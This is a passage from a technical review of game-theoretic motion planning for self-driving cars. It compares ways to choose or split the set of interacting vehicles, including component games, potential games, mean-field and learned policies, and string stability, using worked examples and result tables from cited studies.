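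A single extra arrow can also merge the games. If car 4 observes car 1, the arrows run from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 4, so these four cars form one component and the largest game takes eight times as much work. In a full roundabout where each driver observes only the car in front, the arrows form a loop that puts everyone in one game. This is odd because no two of these drivers observe each other, and Jamgochian and colleagues justify the method by arguing that drivers can negotiate only if they do.

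They tested the method in a simulated roundabout based on drone recordings of traffic. The cars followed the recorded paths, and the planner controlled only their acceleration. Each car observed others within 20 metres, except in a 120-degree wedge behind it. ALGAMES solved the games over a four-second horizon. The table gives averages over five 100-second simulations.

| | Simple car-following rule | One game for everyone | One game per component |
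|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 s | 55.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Speed below target (m/s) | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Players in the largest game | 1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Time per joint plan (s) | 0.005 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

With the simple rule, traffic eventually came to a standstill and new cars ran into the queue. More surprisingly, splitting the game worked better than solving it whole. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute the full game's collisions to the solver failing on large games and to cars appearing before their path was clear. The test therefore shows that smaller games were easier to solve in 2022, but not that their equilibria are better. The full game might do much better with 2026 solvers.

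Computing time fell about threefold, far less than the fortyfold reduction that the cubic rule predicts for games of these average sizes. One likely reason is that the forecast cars remain in each game as extra variables and constraints. The method still took 2.2 seconds per plan, which is far too slow for driving. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this partly to their complicated formulas for the cars' paths.

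The definition of who observes whom would need to change for a highway merge. If B is in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, it enters the ego vehicle's blind wedge once it is more than 2 metres behind. The ego vehicle would then plan without B, even though it needs B to make room and a real driver would check the mirrors.

In dense traffic, components can become very large even if each car has few links. Suppose cars are scattered at random along a three-lane highway, with 25 per kilometre in each lane, and the planner links every pair within a set distance of each other. A component ends only at an empty stretch longer than that distance. With a limit of 20 metres, the average component has between four and five cars. With the 60-metre reach calculated earlier, it has about 90, although each car is linked to only about nine others. In a jam with 100 cars per kilometre in each lane, even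 the 20-metre limit gives components of about 400 cars. The planner must then solve one very large game, unless the designer replaces some links with forecasts.

### Checking whether cars can affect each other

In *Factorization of Dynamic Games over Spatio-Temporal Resources*, Zanardi, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) split a game only after checking that the cars in different parts won't need the same piece of road at the same time. They divide the road into cells 1.5 metres long and list the cells each car could occupy at each future moment, with a margin for safety distances. If two cars' lists never share a cell at the same moment, neither car can change the other's best plan. The planner can then solve for each car separately and still get a solution to the full game.

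It repeats the check for every future state it considers, so cars can move into separate games partway through a plan. For example, two cars approaching a crossing may need to be in the same game until one goes first. After that, they no longer compete for the same road, and the rest of the plan splits into two single-car problems. In a small example in the paper, this reduces seven two-player decisions to one.

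A second version of the check splits the scene more often. It first computes the plan each car would follow if it were alone. If these solo plans don't overlap, they already form an equilibrium, because each car has its lowest possible cost and can't gain by changing plan. This condition is weaker, since the cars could still get in each other's way if one of them departed from its solo plan. The check can use solo plans only for single cars. When a group must play a game, its plans aren't known until the game is solved, so the check has to include every cell the group could reach.

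Zanardi and colleagues tested both versions at a simulated intersection with several lanes. Every two seconds, each car could speed up, slow down or keep its speed.

| Cars | No splitting | Split by reachable road | Split by solo plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 s | 0.85 s | 0.82 s |
| 3 | 26.7 s | 11.5 s | 8.8 s |
| 4 | 1,568 s | 63.5 s | 54.2 s |
| 5 | out of memory | 989 s | 591 s |

With four cars, splitting the game by solo plans reduced the number of states from 465,567 to 10,041. Adding a fifth car still increased the computing time elevenfold, so splitting delayed the exponential growth but didn't remove it. Zanardi and colleagues expect that a faster programming language could speed up the method 100 to 1,000 times, which would cut the time for five cars to between 0.6 and 6 seconds. The solver that planned for eight racing cars in 2026 is faster still, but it searches near a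 first guess, whereas this method searches every state on its grid.

The stricter check rarely helps on a busy highway. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s² might be anywhere along a 123-metre stretch after five seconds. If there is a car every 40 metres, each car's stretch overlaps those of the three cars ahead and the three behind, so the whole lane forms one component.

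Solo plans work much better while everyone keeps to the same speed, since none of the plans overlap. But when the ego vehicle wants to merge in front of B, their solo plans conflict, so they have to play a game. The planner must then account for everywhere B could be, including stopped in its lane. The solo plans of the next two cars behind B pass through some of those positions, so those cars join the game. They might brake too, which brings in the cars behind them, and so on to the back of the queue. Once everyone is in one component, the planner has to solve the full game after already spending time on the checks. With only two cars at the intersection, the checks made the planner about 20% slower than not splitting.

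### Separate games with each neighbour

In the pairwise approach, the ego vehicle plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour and follows the most cautious answer. If each agent can go or yield, ten neighbours require ten games with four outcomes each, while a single game with all eleven agents would have 2,048 outcomes. Each game stays small however dense the traffic is, but the approach can cause the needless yielding and deadlock described earlier.

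Pairwise games can also make the ego vehicle take too much risk. Suppose waiting would delay it by 5 seconds, and going would add discomfort and risk equivalent to a 4-second delay for each of two cars that will hold their speed. In each pairwise game, going has the lower penalty, 4 seconds against 5, so even the more cautious of the two answers is to go. In a single game with both cars, the penalty for going is 8 seconds, so the ego vehicle should wait.

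Liu, Wan and colleagues split a game into smaller games that share only the ego vehicle. For each agent whose path crosses the ego vehicle's, they form a branch containing that agent and every agent that affects it, directly or through others. Branches with no agents in common can go into separate games. For example, if the ego vehicle is agent 1 and the branches are {2, 5}, {3, 6} and {4}, the three games have 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 outcomes, compared with 64 for the full game. If agent 6 also affects agent 4, the last two branches share agent 6 and have to stay in one game, which raises the total to 24.

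Without splitting, a game that includes every agent individually has the same equilibria as the full game, because it is the full game. Splitting it doesn't guarantee this, because the ego vehicle connects all the branches. One game might tell it to go and another to yield. If it yields, the first game's predictions are wrong, since they assumed it would go. The split does preserve an equilibrium if two conditions hold:

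- The ego vehicle makes the same choice in every smaller game.
- That choice is still its best one when the costs from all the branches are added together.

The second condition excludes the example with two cars above, and the planner can check it with a few additions.

In simulated intersections with nine or ten vehicles, the planner took less than 10 milliseconds to decide whether to go or yield. In heavier traffic, more branches share agents, and all the branches can merge into one game. The planner then has to drop the agents that affect the ego vehicle least directly, so it again has to choose which neighbours to model.

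### Replacing a game with an easier one

Game projection keeps every player but changes their cost functions. Liu, Tseng and colleagues use it to replace a game with the closest potential game, which is easier to solve. A game with pairwise costs is already a potential game if both agents in each pair have the same collision cost. Right-of-way rules break this symmetry because they make one driver more responsible than the other for avoiding a crash.

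Any game with a finite list of options is the sum of a potential game and a part in which the players' incentives form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Projecting the game onto the set of potential games removes the cyclic part. The potential game that remains may have different equilibria, so the planner has to check whether its solution is also an equilibrium of the original game.

The robustness margin introduced earlier provides this check. It is half the smallest amount that any player would lose by changing only their own choice at the equilibrium of the projected game. The amount is halved because projection could lower the cost of the equilibrium choice and raise the cost of the alternative. If no cost has changed by more than the margin, the solution is also an equilibrium of the original game. Otherwise, no player can gain more than twice the largest change by deviating.

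Liu, Tseng and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three cars in one lane of a two-lane highway, with a fast car approaching a slow one from behind. In one equilibrium the fast car changes lanes, and in the other the slow car does. Projection changed the costs by at most 0.125, well within the margin of 0.5, so both equilibria remained. The potential game's shared function was lowest when the fast car changed lanes, which fits the rule that the car behind is responsible for avoiding the one in front. The projection took 0.05 seconds.

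That game has only eight outcomes. The projection adjusts every player's cost for every outcome, so ten cars with five options each would require about 98 million adjusted costs. In a dense scene, a planner would need to reduce the number of players or options before using this method.

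## Methods that keep every agent in the plan

Every rule for choosing neighbours will sometimes leave out an agent that matters. Designers accept this because solving every agent's problem jointly takes too long, but three kinds of method might avoid the joint problem. Potential games replace the separate problems with a single function to optimise, while mean-field methods represent a crowd by its density. Learned policies do most of the computing before the car is on the road. If one of these methods worked well enough, a planner could include every agent without ranking them.

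### One function for two cars

Suppose the ego vehicle is merging ahead of B. If both finished the plan exactly where they wanted to be, the gap between them would be 12 metres too short. The ego vehicle can move forward by a metres and B can drop back by b metres, which leaves a shortfall of s = 12 − a − b. Both drivers dislike the shortfall equally, so their costs are

$$J_E=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12s^2,\qquad J_B=\tfrac12b^2+\tfrac12s^2$$

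At the equilibrium, each car moves 4 metres and the gap is still 4 metres short. A planner can find this by minimising a single function:

$$P=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12b^2+\tfrac12s^2$$

As with the shared function for the merge table, if only one driver changes plan, P changes by exactly as much as that driver's own cost.

P counts the shared cost once, whereas the sum of the two drivers' costs counts it twice. Two fully cooperative drivers would minimise that sum by moving 4.8 metres each, reducing the total cost from 32 to 28.8. Hu and colleagues proved that when collision costs are symmetric and no cost is negative, the total cost at P's minimum is at most twice the lowest possible total.

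### When one driver cares more

Suppose the ego vehicle gives the shortfall three times as much weight as B does. At the equilibrium, the ego vehicle moves forward 7.2 metres and B drops back 2.4. If the planner builds P with the average of the two weights, it gets 4.8 metres for each car, so it expects B to drop back twice as far as B will. If the ego vehicle follows that plan and B drops back 2.4 metres, the gap ends up 4.8 metres short, twice the shortfall at the true equilibrium.

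Hu and colleagues give a limit on this error. If the planner averages the weights, no driver can save more than

$$T\,K_{\max}\,\max_i\sum_{j\neq i}|\lambda_{ij}-\lambda_{ji}|$$

by changing plan alone. Here T is the horizon, $K_{\max}$ is the highest value of the collision penalty, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is how much driver i cares about getting close to driver j. With weights of 3 and 1, the limit is twice the most that collisions could ever cost B, which is too loose to be useful. It can also grow with every car the planner adds.

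There is a better fix for two cars. Multiplying a driver's whole cost by a constant doesn't change what that driver does, and caring a third as much about the gap is the same as caring three times as much about one's own target. The planner can therefore multiply B's cost by 3, so that both drivers have the same weight on the gap. The shared function becomes

$$P=\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac32b^2+\tfrac32s^2$$

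and its lowest point gives the correct 7.2 and 2.4 metres.

This works for any two drivers who both care at least a little about the gap. With three or more, the weights also have to be consistent around every loop of cars. Suppose that, among three cars on a roundabout, each driver cares twice as much about the car ahead as that car's driver cares about the one behind. The planner would have to double the multiplier from each car to the next, so the first car's multiplier would have to equal eight times itself. An exact fix is also impossible if a driver watches the car ahead but that car's driver ignores the one behind, which is roughly how people follow each other on a highway.

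An approximate fix can still help a lot. In a simulation with nine vehicles whose weights nearly met the condition, one vehicle could initially cut its cost by 65% by changing its plan while the others kept theirs. After Hu and colleagues chose the best multipliers, no vehicle could cut its cost by more than 4% this way.

They also represented right of way without making collision costs unequal. At a simulated junction with eight vehicles, they penalised cars on the major road 30 times as heavily for departing from their target speed. The second car in each queue on the minor road then slowed down and waited. However, each car follows a rule that depends only on its own state and the time, so it doesn't respond if another car brakes unexpectedly.

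### Solve times with a shared function

The shared function still contains every agent's plan. Potential iLQR, the usual method for minimising it, is faster than the solvers it replaces at every size, but its running time also grows with the cube of the number of players. Reducing that growth requires a further step.

*Distributed Potential iLQR* (Williams, Chen and Mehr, 2023) gives each agent a smaller problem, which includes only the agents whose predicted paths come within a set distance of its own at some point in the next four seconds. In the paper's example, this problem includes collisions between the agent and its neighbours but not between two neighbours, so one neighbour's predicted path could run straight through the other. The agents also share their plans, which human drivers can't do.

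Williams (2023), in *Distributed Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning for Multi-Agent Interactions*, compares solving the full planning problem with a distributed method that splits it into smaller ones. In simulations from 30 random starting positions, the distributed method was faster at every group size, and the gap widened as the researchers added agents. With a time limit on each plan, the full method's results became erratic above six agents, while the distributed method's stayed consistent. The researchers also used the distributed method to fly five small quadrotors, but planning still took longer as the space became more crowded. Williams writes that the design can scale to any number of agents, but this holds only if each agent has a limited number of neighbours, so much of the method's speed depends on that limit.

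*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, the 2025 paper whose planner treats each possible intention as a separate player, criticises this split because agents move in and out of range during a long plan. Using predicted paths reduces that problem but doesn't remove it, since the predictions may be wrong. The paper's planner keeps every player and divides the computation among them. Each player plans its own path in parallel, with a penalty for getting close to each of the others. The two players in each pair keep separate copies of their penalty and adjust them towards agreement after each round.

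The table shows solve times in seconds for three vehicles at an intersection, as the researchers increased the number of intentions.

| Method | 5 players | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLQGames | 254 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 | over 600 |
| Potential iLQR | 0.25 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 |
| 2025 planner, one process | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
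| 2025 planner, one process per player | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.143 | 0.182 |

Potential iLQR took 164 times as long with 25 players as with 5, somewhat more than the 125 times that the cubic rule predicts. The 2025 planner took only 4.9 times as long on a single process, so its time doesn't grow more slowly just because it uses more processors.

The comparison with iLQGames is less convincing. In 2019 that solver handled two cars and a pedestrian in a quarter of a second, and by the cubic rule five players should take about one second. In this test it took 254 seconds and produced a plan with 38 times the cost of the others, which suggests that it was badly suited to the test or poorly tuned for it.

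The 25 players represent only three cars: one version of the ego vehicle and twelve versions of each of the other two. The twelve versions of one car follow similar paths and never have to avoid each other, whereas 25 real cars at one intersection would all compete for the same space. The planner also assumes symmetric collision costs. This planner is the most promising evidence that a planner could include every agent and still finish on time, but it needs to be tested with many vehicles.

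### Replacing the crowd with its density

A mean-field method doesn't follow individual agents. It plans for one typical agent surrounded by a crowd:

1. Guess how the density of the crowd will change over the next few seconds.
2. Find the best plan for a typical agent, given that density.
3. Calculate the density that would result if everybody followed this plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the density stops changing.

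Planning with the density of agents, instead of tracking each one, takes no longer for a thousand agents than for fifty. The density is a good approximation when the agents are similar and each has little effect on the others. Suppose a thousand people are leaving a stadium and the planner predicts from the density that 100 of them will be in a certain area. If they move more or less independently, the real number will usually be within about 20 of that, and removing any one person hardly changes anybody else's route.

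On a highway with 25 cars per kilometre in each lane, a 20-metre stretch contains half a car on average. The stretch is actually either empty or occupied, and the ego vehicle must determine which before it moves over. When one car cuts in, the density over the next kilometre barely changes, but the driver behind may have to brake hard. Hu and colleagues make the same objection and add that the method overlooks differences in what drivers want. A density could still help forecast traffic beyond the neighbour set, where the planner mainly needs the speed of each lane.

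### Doing the work before the drive

A learned policy is a neural network that takes in what the car observes and outputs steering and acceleration. Training may take millions of simulated steps, but on the road the car needs only one pass through the network for each action. If the network processes each neighbour separately and then combines the results, doubling the number of neighbours at most roughly doubles the work, which is much less than under the cubic rule. However, there is no guarantee that the cars have reached an equilibrium.

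Many of these policies learn by self-play, in which copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulation, so the traffic improves as the network does. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that GIGAFLOW, a self-play system from 2025, averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and leaving the road. At 50 km/h, that is nearly seven years of non-stop driving. The paper also describes an attempt to reproduce the result with a simulator called PufferDrive and a modified training process, but the attempt fell short of GIGAFLOW's performance.

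GIGAFLOW's cars drove among copies of themselves. Cars that learn together can settle on the same habits about who goes first, which keeps them from choosing different equilibria, but a human driver hasn't learned those habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. To address this, it adds a reward for driving the way a model of human drivers would. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW also used only synthetic maps and cars that all handled the same way.

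Moving the computation into training doesn't eliminate it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that recent simulators run hundreds of thousands of steps per second. At a tenth of a second per step, 200,000 steps cover more than five hours of driving. But direct self-play still requires too much computation for large networks that drive from camera images, because each step requires running and updating the network.

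GIGAFLOW's record also can't show that a driver should keep track of everyone, because the network may receive only the nearest few cars as input. If so, the designer applied the nearest-neighbour rule before training started.

### When more neighbours make a policy worse

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *TSC*, tested what happens when a learned policy uses fewer of the cars it observes. Each simulated car observes four others. A network ranks the four by how likely their paths are to cross the car's own and by who is likely to go first, and the policy uses only the top two. If the ranking clearly indicates that the car should yield to one of those two, training treats that one as a leader, as in a leader-follower game.

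The table gives the percentage of time steps with at least one collision. The cloverleaf starts with 20 cars and the other scenes with 8.

| Method | Cloverleaf | Skewed intersection | Merge | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two neighbours (full TSC method) | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All four neighbours | 1.00 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| Random ranking | 0.30 | 1.62 | 1.11 | 1.79 |
| No leaders and followers | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 1.91 |
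| Mean-field policy | 1.71 | 7.75 | 4.37 | 5.57 |
| Ordinary learned policy | 1.67 | 6.40 | 4.28 | 5.06 |

Using all four neighbours made collisions much more common in every scene. In the merge, the rate rose from 0.03% to 0.97%, or from less than half a step to about 12 steps per one-minute run. One crash can last several steps, so these figures don't give the number of crashes. The mean-field policy had the highest collision rate in all four scenes, but it was usually only slightly higher than that of an ordinary policy that handles neighbours individually, so averaging the neighbours can't explain most of its collisions.

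In a separate comparison of policies with one, two, three and five neighbours, policies with two had the fewest collisions between cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy with one neighbour leaves out the second car in a conflict, while one with more than two gives too little attention to the most important cars.

One possible explanation is the driving itself. If every car responds to four others, their reactions can form loops, in which each car adjusts to a change it helped to cause. Responding to fewer cars would break some of these loops.

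The results fit better with a problem in training. All the cars learn to maximise their average reward, so the best policy with four neighbours should be at least as good as the best one with two, because it could ignore the other two. Yet in three of the four scenes, choosing two neighbours by a random ranking led to fewer collisions than using all four neighbours. Discarding neighbours at random seems unlikely to improve the driving unless the network had failed to learn how to use the information about them.

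The leader-follower structure affects how the network learns, but the policy doesn't use the leaders' predicted actions when it drives. Removing the structure still raised the collision rate in the merge from 0.03% to 0.78%, so a change in training alone can have an effect almost as large as the filter's. Each policy trained on only about a million simulation steps. A simulator running 200,000 steps per second could produce that much experience in under two minutes, even counting every car's steps separately. Training both versions for a thousand times as long would show whether the four-neighbour policy catches up.

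### Attention spread over too many agents

*Not All Agents Matter* attributes a similar failure to attention, the part of a network that sets the weight of each input. The weights add up to 1, so if they are nearly equal, each of 50 agents gets about 2%. The paper's driving system, GameAD, uses its collision-risk estimates to keep only the riskiest few agents, and raises their attention scores according to risk. The largest increase multiplies an agent's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the weights start equal and only one agent gets that increase, its share is 13% among 50 agents and 65% among 5.

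A network can learn to focus on the dangerous agent without a filter. If it gave that agent a weight 400 times as large as each of the others, the agent would receive 89% of the attention in a group of 50. So including many agents in the input doesn't necessarily dilute attention to the dangerous one, although the network may need many training examples to learn such a large difference in weights.

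Removing the risk-based attention from GameAD raised its average collision rate from 0.08% to 0.15%. The test set has 150 recorded drives with about 40 test moments each, so the difference is roughly four plans out of about 6,000. The recorded cars also couldn't react to the planned path. In a simulator where traffic could respond, GameAD completed 19.43% of routes successfully, compared with 16.71% for SparseDrive, an earlier system, but GameAD's other improvements could account for the difference.

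The results are also sensitive to tuning. In a version of GameAD that used less of the car's history, halving or doubling the weight on risk raised the collision rate from 0.088% to about 0.13%. The main test removed the risk scores and the filter together, so it can't show whether ignoring the other agents helped or whether telling the network which agents were dangerous would have been enough.

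Game solvers, unlike trained networks, don't have to learn which agents matter. In the ten-agent simulations by Qiu and colleagues, the full game kept the ego agent furthest from the others. Jamgochian and colleagues attributed the full game's poor results at the roundabout partly to solver failures. Including every agent seems to hurt performance mainly when the solver or network can't handle the extra agents. A filter is still sensible when training is limited, but the number of neighbours that works best today may be too small for a network with more training.

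## When leaving agents out fails

A better ranking of agents would fix many planning mistakes, such as the nearest-neighbour rule's poor choices in crowded grids. But a planner can choose the most important agents and still do harm, because some dangers come from a long chain of cars, from two other drivers getting in each other's way, or from somebody the sensors can't detect.

### Braking that grows along a line of cars

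If every driver in a line brakes slightly harder than the driver ahead, so that a drop in speed grows by 10% at each car, the drop is 6.7 times as large after 20 cars (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). When the first car slows by 1 m/s in traffic moving at 25 m/s, the driver about 34 cars back has to stop. With a reaction time of 1.36 seconds per driver, that stop comes 46 seconds after the first car slows, too late for a five-second plan to include it.

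Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, produced a jam like this on a test track. They put 22 cars on a 230-metre ring and asked the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, then small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 km/h. With a single lane and no junctions, each driver's only neighbours were the car ahead and the car behind. A planner that modelled only those two cars could still have helped create the jam if it followed the car ahead as the human drivers did.

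Whether a car makes a wave larger depends on how it follows, as a simple cruise controller shows. Let its acceleration be

$$a=k_s\,(s-s_0-hv)+k_v\,\Delta v$$

where s is the gap, $s_0$ is the gap at standstill, h is the desired time gap, v is the car's speed, and Δv is how much faster the car ahead is going. The constants $k_s$ and $k_v$ set how strongly the controller reacts. If the speed of the car ahead rises and falls slightly, the follower's speed never varies by more than that, at any frequency, only if

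$$h^2k_s+2hk_v\ge 2$$

With $k_s$ = 0.2 and $k_v$ = 0.5, a time gap of two seconds gives 2.8, which passes. A gap of one second gives 1.2, which fails, and the worst oscillations grow by about 6% at each car, or threefold over 20 cars. These oscillations have a period of about 24 seconds, so a five-second plan covers only about a fifth of a cycle.

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances don't grow along it. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested the adaptive cruise control systems of seven 2018 car models and found that none were string stable. But in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) repeated the ring experiment with more than 20 cars and damped the waves by automatically controlling the speed of just one.

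*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes a later field trial with 100 automated cars on an open highway near Nashville in November 2022. A central planner used live traffic data to send each car a target speed, and the car's own controller managed the gap ahead. A planner can likewise use a summary of traffic far ahead without including any of those cars as players in its game.

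These waves may have little effect on the ego vehicle, beyond making it brake and accelerate more often. Most of the harm falls on drivers behind, who don't appear in its cost function. Adding the car directly behind as a player wouldn't help much, since the disturbance grows by only a few per cent there and becomes serious dozens of cars later. Penalising the ego vehicle for amplifying changes in speed is more effective and requires no extra players.

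General courtesy doesn't seem to be enough to improve traffic flow much. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (Buckman, Karaman and Rus, 2023) simulated drivers who plan by a form of iterative best response, some of whom gave weight to other drivers' rewards as well as their own. Changing the share of these prosocial drivers had only a minor effect on overall flow, and the benefits went disproportionately to selfish and fast drivers. The drivers preferred different speeds and could change lanes to let others pass, so the study tested ordinary courtesy rather than the damping of traffic waves.

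### Two other cars in conflict

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane, car C is alongside in the middle lane, and car D is in the left-hand lane. D starts to move into the middle lane without noticing C, and C swerves right to avoid it. D never gets within a lane of the ego vehicle, and C would have kept straight on if D had not moved. A rule that scores each car by its own motion could rank both low.

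The planner loses time if it leaves D out. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane is 0.85 metres from the line. If C swerves with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it crosses into the ego vehicle's lane after 0.75 seconds. If D drifts sideways at 1 m/s and C takes a second to react, a planner that predicts the whole sequence when D starts to move has 2.6 seconds before C crosses the line. Braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle can slow by 6 m/s in 0.75 seconds and by about 21 m/s in 2.6 seconds.

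Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, looked for conflicts of this kind by turning a traffic prediction model into an adversary that controls one or two cars near the ego vehicle. It first picks the most promising attacker, then the best partner for it, and then estimates whether using both would do more damage than using one.

Each attacker is trained by comparing the ego vehicle's score with and without that car's attack. Training also compares the scores when both attackers drive normally and when both attack, because a car that does little damage alone may be critical in combination with another. In one example, two cars close off the ego vehicle's path and cause a collision or a near miss. The ego vehicle's worst results were worse when attacks could use two cars than when they used one.

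Across seven planners, the adversarial traffic modestly lowered the average score, from 70.24 to 67.46 out of 100, mostly through slower progress and less time to collision. Two planners' collision scores improved slightly. Nie and colleagues didn't vary the number of neighbours that a planner considered, so the results support looking for joint threats but don't measure how much worse a planner does when it leaves out one of the two cars.

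The same two-step search could help choose neighbours. A planner would choose the most important car first, then score each remaining car by how much it matters given the first. With nine candidates, this takes 9 + 8 = 17 evaluations, whereas scoring every possible pair takes 36. It could still miss a pair in which neither car looks important alone. The planner could instead make C a player and keep D as a moving obstacle, which works if the forecast includes a possible lane change by D.

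Training against such attacks also helps. After Nie and colleagues retrained one planner, the adversarial traffic lowered its score by 3.14 points instead of 4.15. Its score on a set of difficult recorded scenes rose from 77.45 to 80.05.

### When every pair is safe but the group is not

Suppose the car ahead of the ego vehicle brakes hard while another car follows very closely and a third is alongside. The ego vehicle could avoid any one of these cars alone, by braking for the car ahead, keeping its speed for the follower, or staying in its lane for the car alongside. With all three present, braking risks a collision from behind, keeping its speed means hitting the car ahead, and swerving means hitting the car alongside.

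*Multi-vehicle collision avoidance via Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and mixed integer programming* (Chen, Shih and Tomlin, 2016) uses reachability analysis, which finds the states from which one vehicle can avoid another whatever the other does. For two vehicles at fixed speeds on a flat plane, the relative state has three numbers (two coordinates and a heading). A third vehicle raises this to six, so a grid with 100 values per number grows from a million points to a trillion.

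They therefore compute only the two-vehicle solution, then use an optimisation to decide which vehicle should avoid which. This guarantees safety for three vehicles under the paper's conditions. The method also works with more vehicles, though without the same guarantee, and in simulation it did much better than pairwise avoidance alone. The guarantee may stop at three because three vehicles form three pairs, so each vehicle can be responsible for one pair, while four vehicles form six pairs, which is more than they can cover if each can avoid only one other at a time.

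Responsibility-Sensitive Safety appears to contradict this. It is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that a car needs to check only its own relation to each other car, and that nobody will crash if everybody follows the rules. For two cars in a lane, the rear car has to keep a distance of at least

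$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it responds. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car may brake as hard as $b_{\max}$.

The two results rest on different assumptions about what the other vehicles do and how a vehicle can escape. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car that is too close to several cars ahead can respond to all of them by braking. Braking doesn't violate its duty to the car behind, because that driver is responsible for the distance between them. In the reachability problem, the other vehicle may act in whatever way makes a collision hardest to avoid. An aircraft also can't stop in mid-air, and avoiding two approaching aircraft may require turns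 in opposite directions.

Real drivers often don't meet the first set of assumptions. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 53 metres. The most common time gap in dense German traffic is 0.9 to 1 second, which is about 25 metres at that speed. A self-driving car that follows the rules may therefore still be hit from behind when it brakes, even though the other driver would be to blame.

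Pairwise checks are still useful because they take little computation. A planner can run one for each of thirty vehicles in sensor range, including those it left out of the game. But cars that require conflicting responses, such as the one ahead and the one following too closely, need to be in the same planning problem.

### Cars with different neighbour sets

A car may count on another driver to react when that driver isn't paying attention to it. In the merge where the gap is 12 metres too short and both drivers dislike the shortfall equally, each moves 4 metres if they respond to each other. If B ignores the ego vehicle, B doesn't move. The table shows the outcomes under different assumptions, using the same cost functions as before.

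| How the ego vehicle plans | What B does | Final shortfall | Cost to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects B to react | Plays the same game | 4 m | 16 |
| Expects B not to move | Expects the ego vehicle not to move | 0 m | 18 |
| Expects B not to move | Ignores the ego vehicle | 6 m | 36 |
| Expects B to react | Ignores the ego vehicle | 8 m | 40 |

Two cars that both use fixed forecasts do almost as well here as two that both use game-theoretic planning. The results are worst when a planner relies on the other car to react and it doesn't.

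Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, found crashes with this cause. Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 difficult simulated scenes, 30 of which require lane changes. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others ignore it until it has fully merged. A planner that combined a car-following rule with a standard rule for when to change lanes reached the correct lane in 52% of these scenes and avoided collisions in 80%. Some collisions happened because the planner wrongly expected cars approaching from behind to brake, and others because it steered unsteadily.

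A similar problem occurred in the roundabout simulations by Jamgochian and colleagues. Cars following the simple car-following rule occasionally collided, even before traffic came to a standstill, when two merging cars didn't observe each other. Their game-based method depends on knowing who observes whom, but it isn't always possible to tell whether a human driver has noticed the ego vehicle.

The planner in *Driving is a Game* partly remedies this by relying less on the game when a driver doesn't move as the game predicted. Distelzweig and colleagues found that this increased the time to collision, especially in interPlan's lane-change scenes. But a wrong prediction takes time to detect. If the game predicts that B will brake at 2 m/s² and B keeps its speed, B is only 25 centimetres ahead of the prediction after half a second and 1 metre ahead after a second. The ego vehicle should therefore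 keep a way out for at least that long.

In 2023, Chahine and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied games in which agents model different sets of players, although researchers had studied errors in the assumed costs. Agents in their own simulations could model different sets because each chose its own neighbours, yet the better local games roughly matched the full game in the nine-agent test. Different neighbour sets therefore don't always cause problems, at least when all the agents are trying to avoid each other.

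Agreeing on who goes first may matter more. In the learned-driving experiments by Zhang and colleagues, cars under the ordinary policy chose their actions at the same time. XP-MARL extended this policy with a central controller that assigned priorities and told each car what higher-priority cars would do. The share of time steps with a collision fell from 4.28% to 0.24% in the merge and from 6.40% to 1.66% at the skewed intersection. Human drivers can't receive such instructions, but lane markings and right-of-way rules give them some of the same information.

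A neighbour set can also change too often, which may make a car start to merge and then hesitate. Zhang and colleagues reduce a similar instability by requiring a clear margin before one car treats another as a leader. They also clear the training data of short loops in which A yields to B, B to C and C to A.

A planner that solves games can add a new player immediately and keep the one it replaces for another half second. During that half second, going from four players to five roughly doubles the computation time under the cubic rule. If that takes too long, the planner can treat the outgoing car as a moving obstacle so that the car stays in the plan.

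### Agents the car can't see

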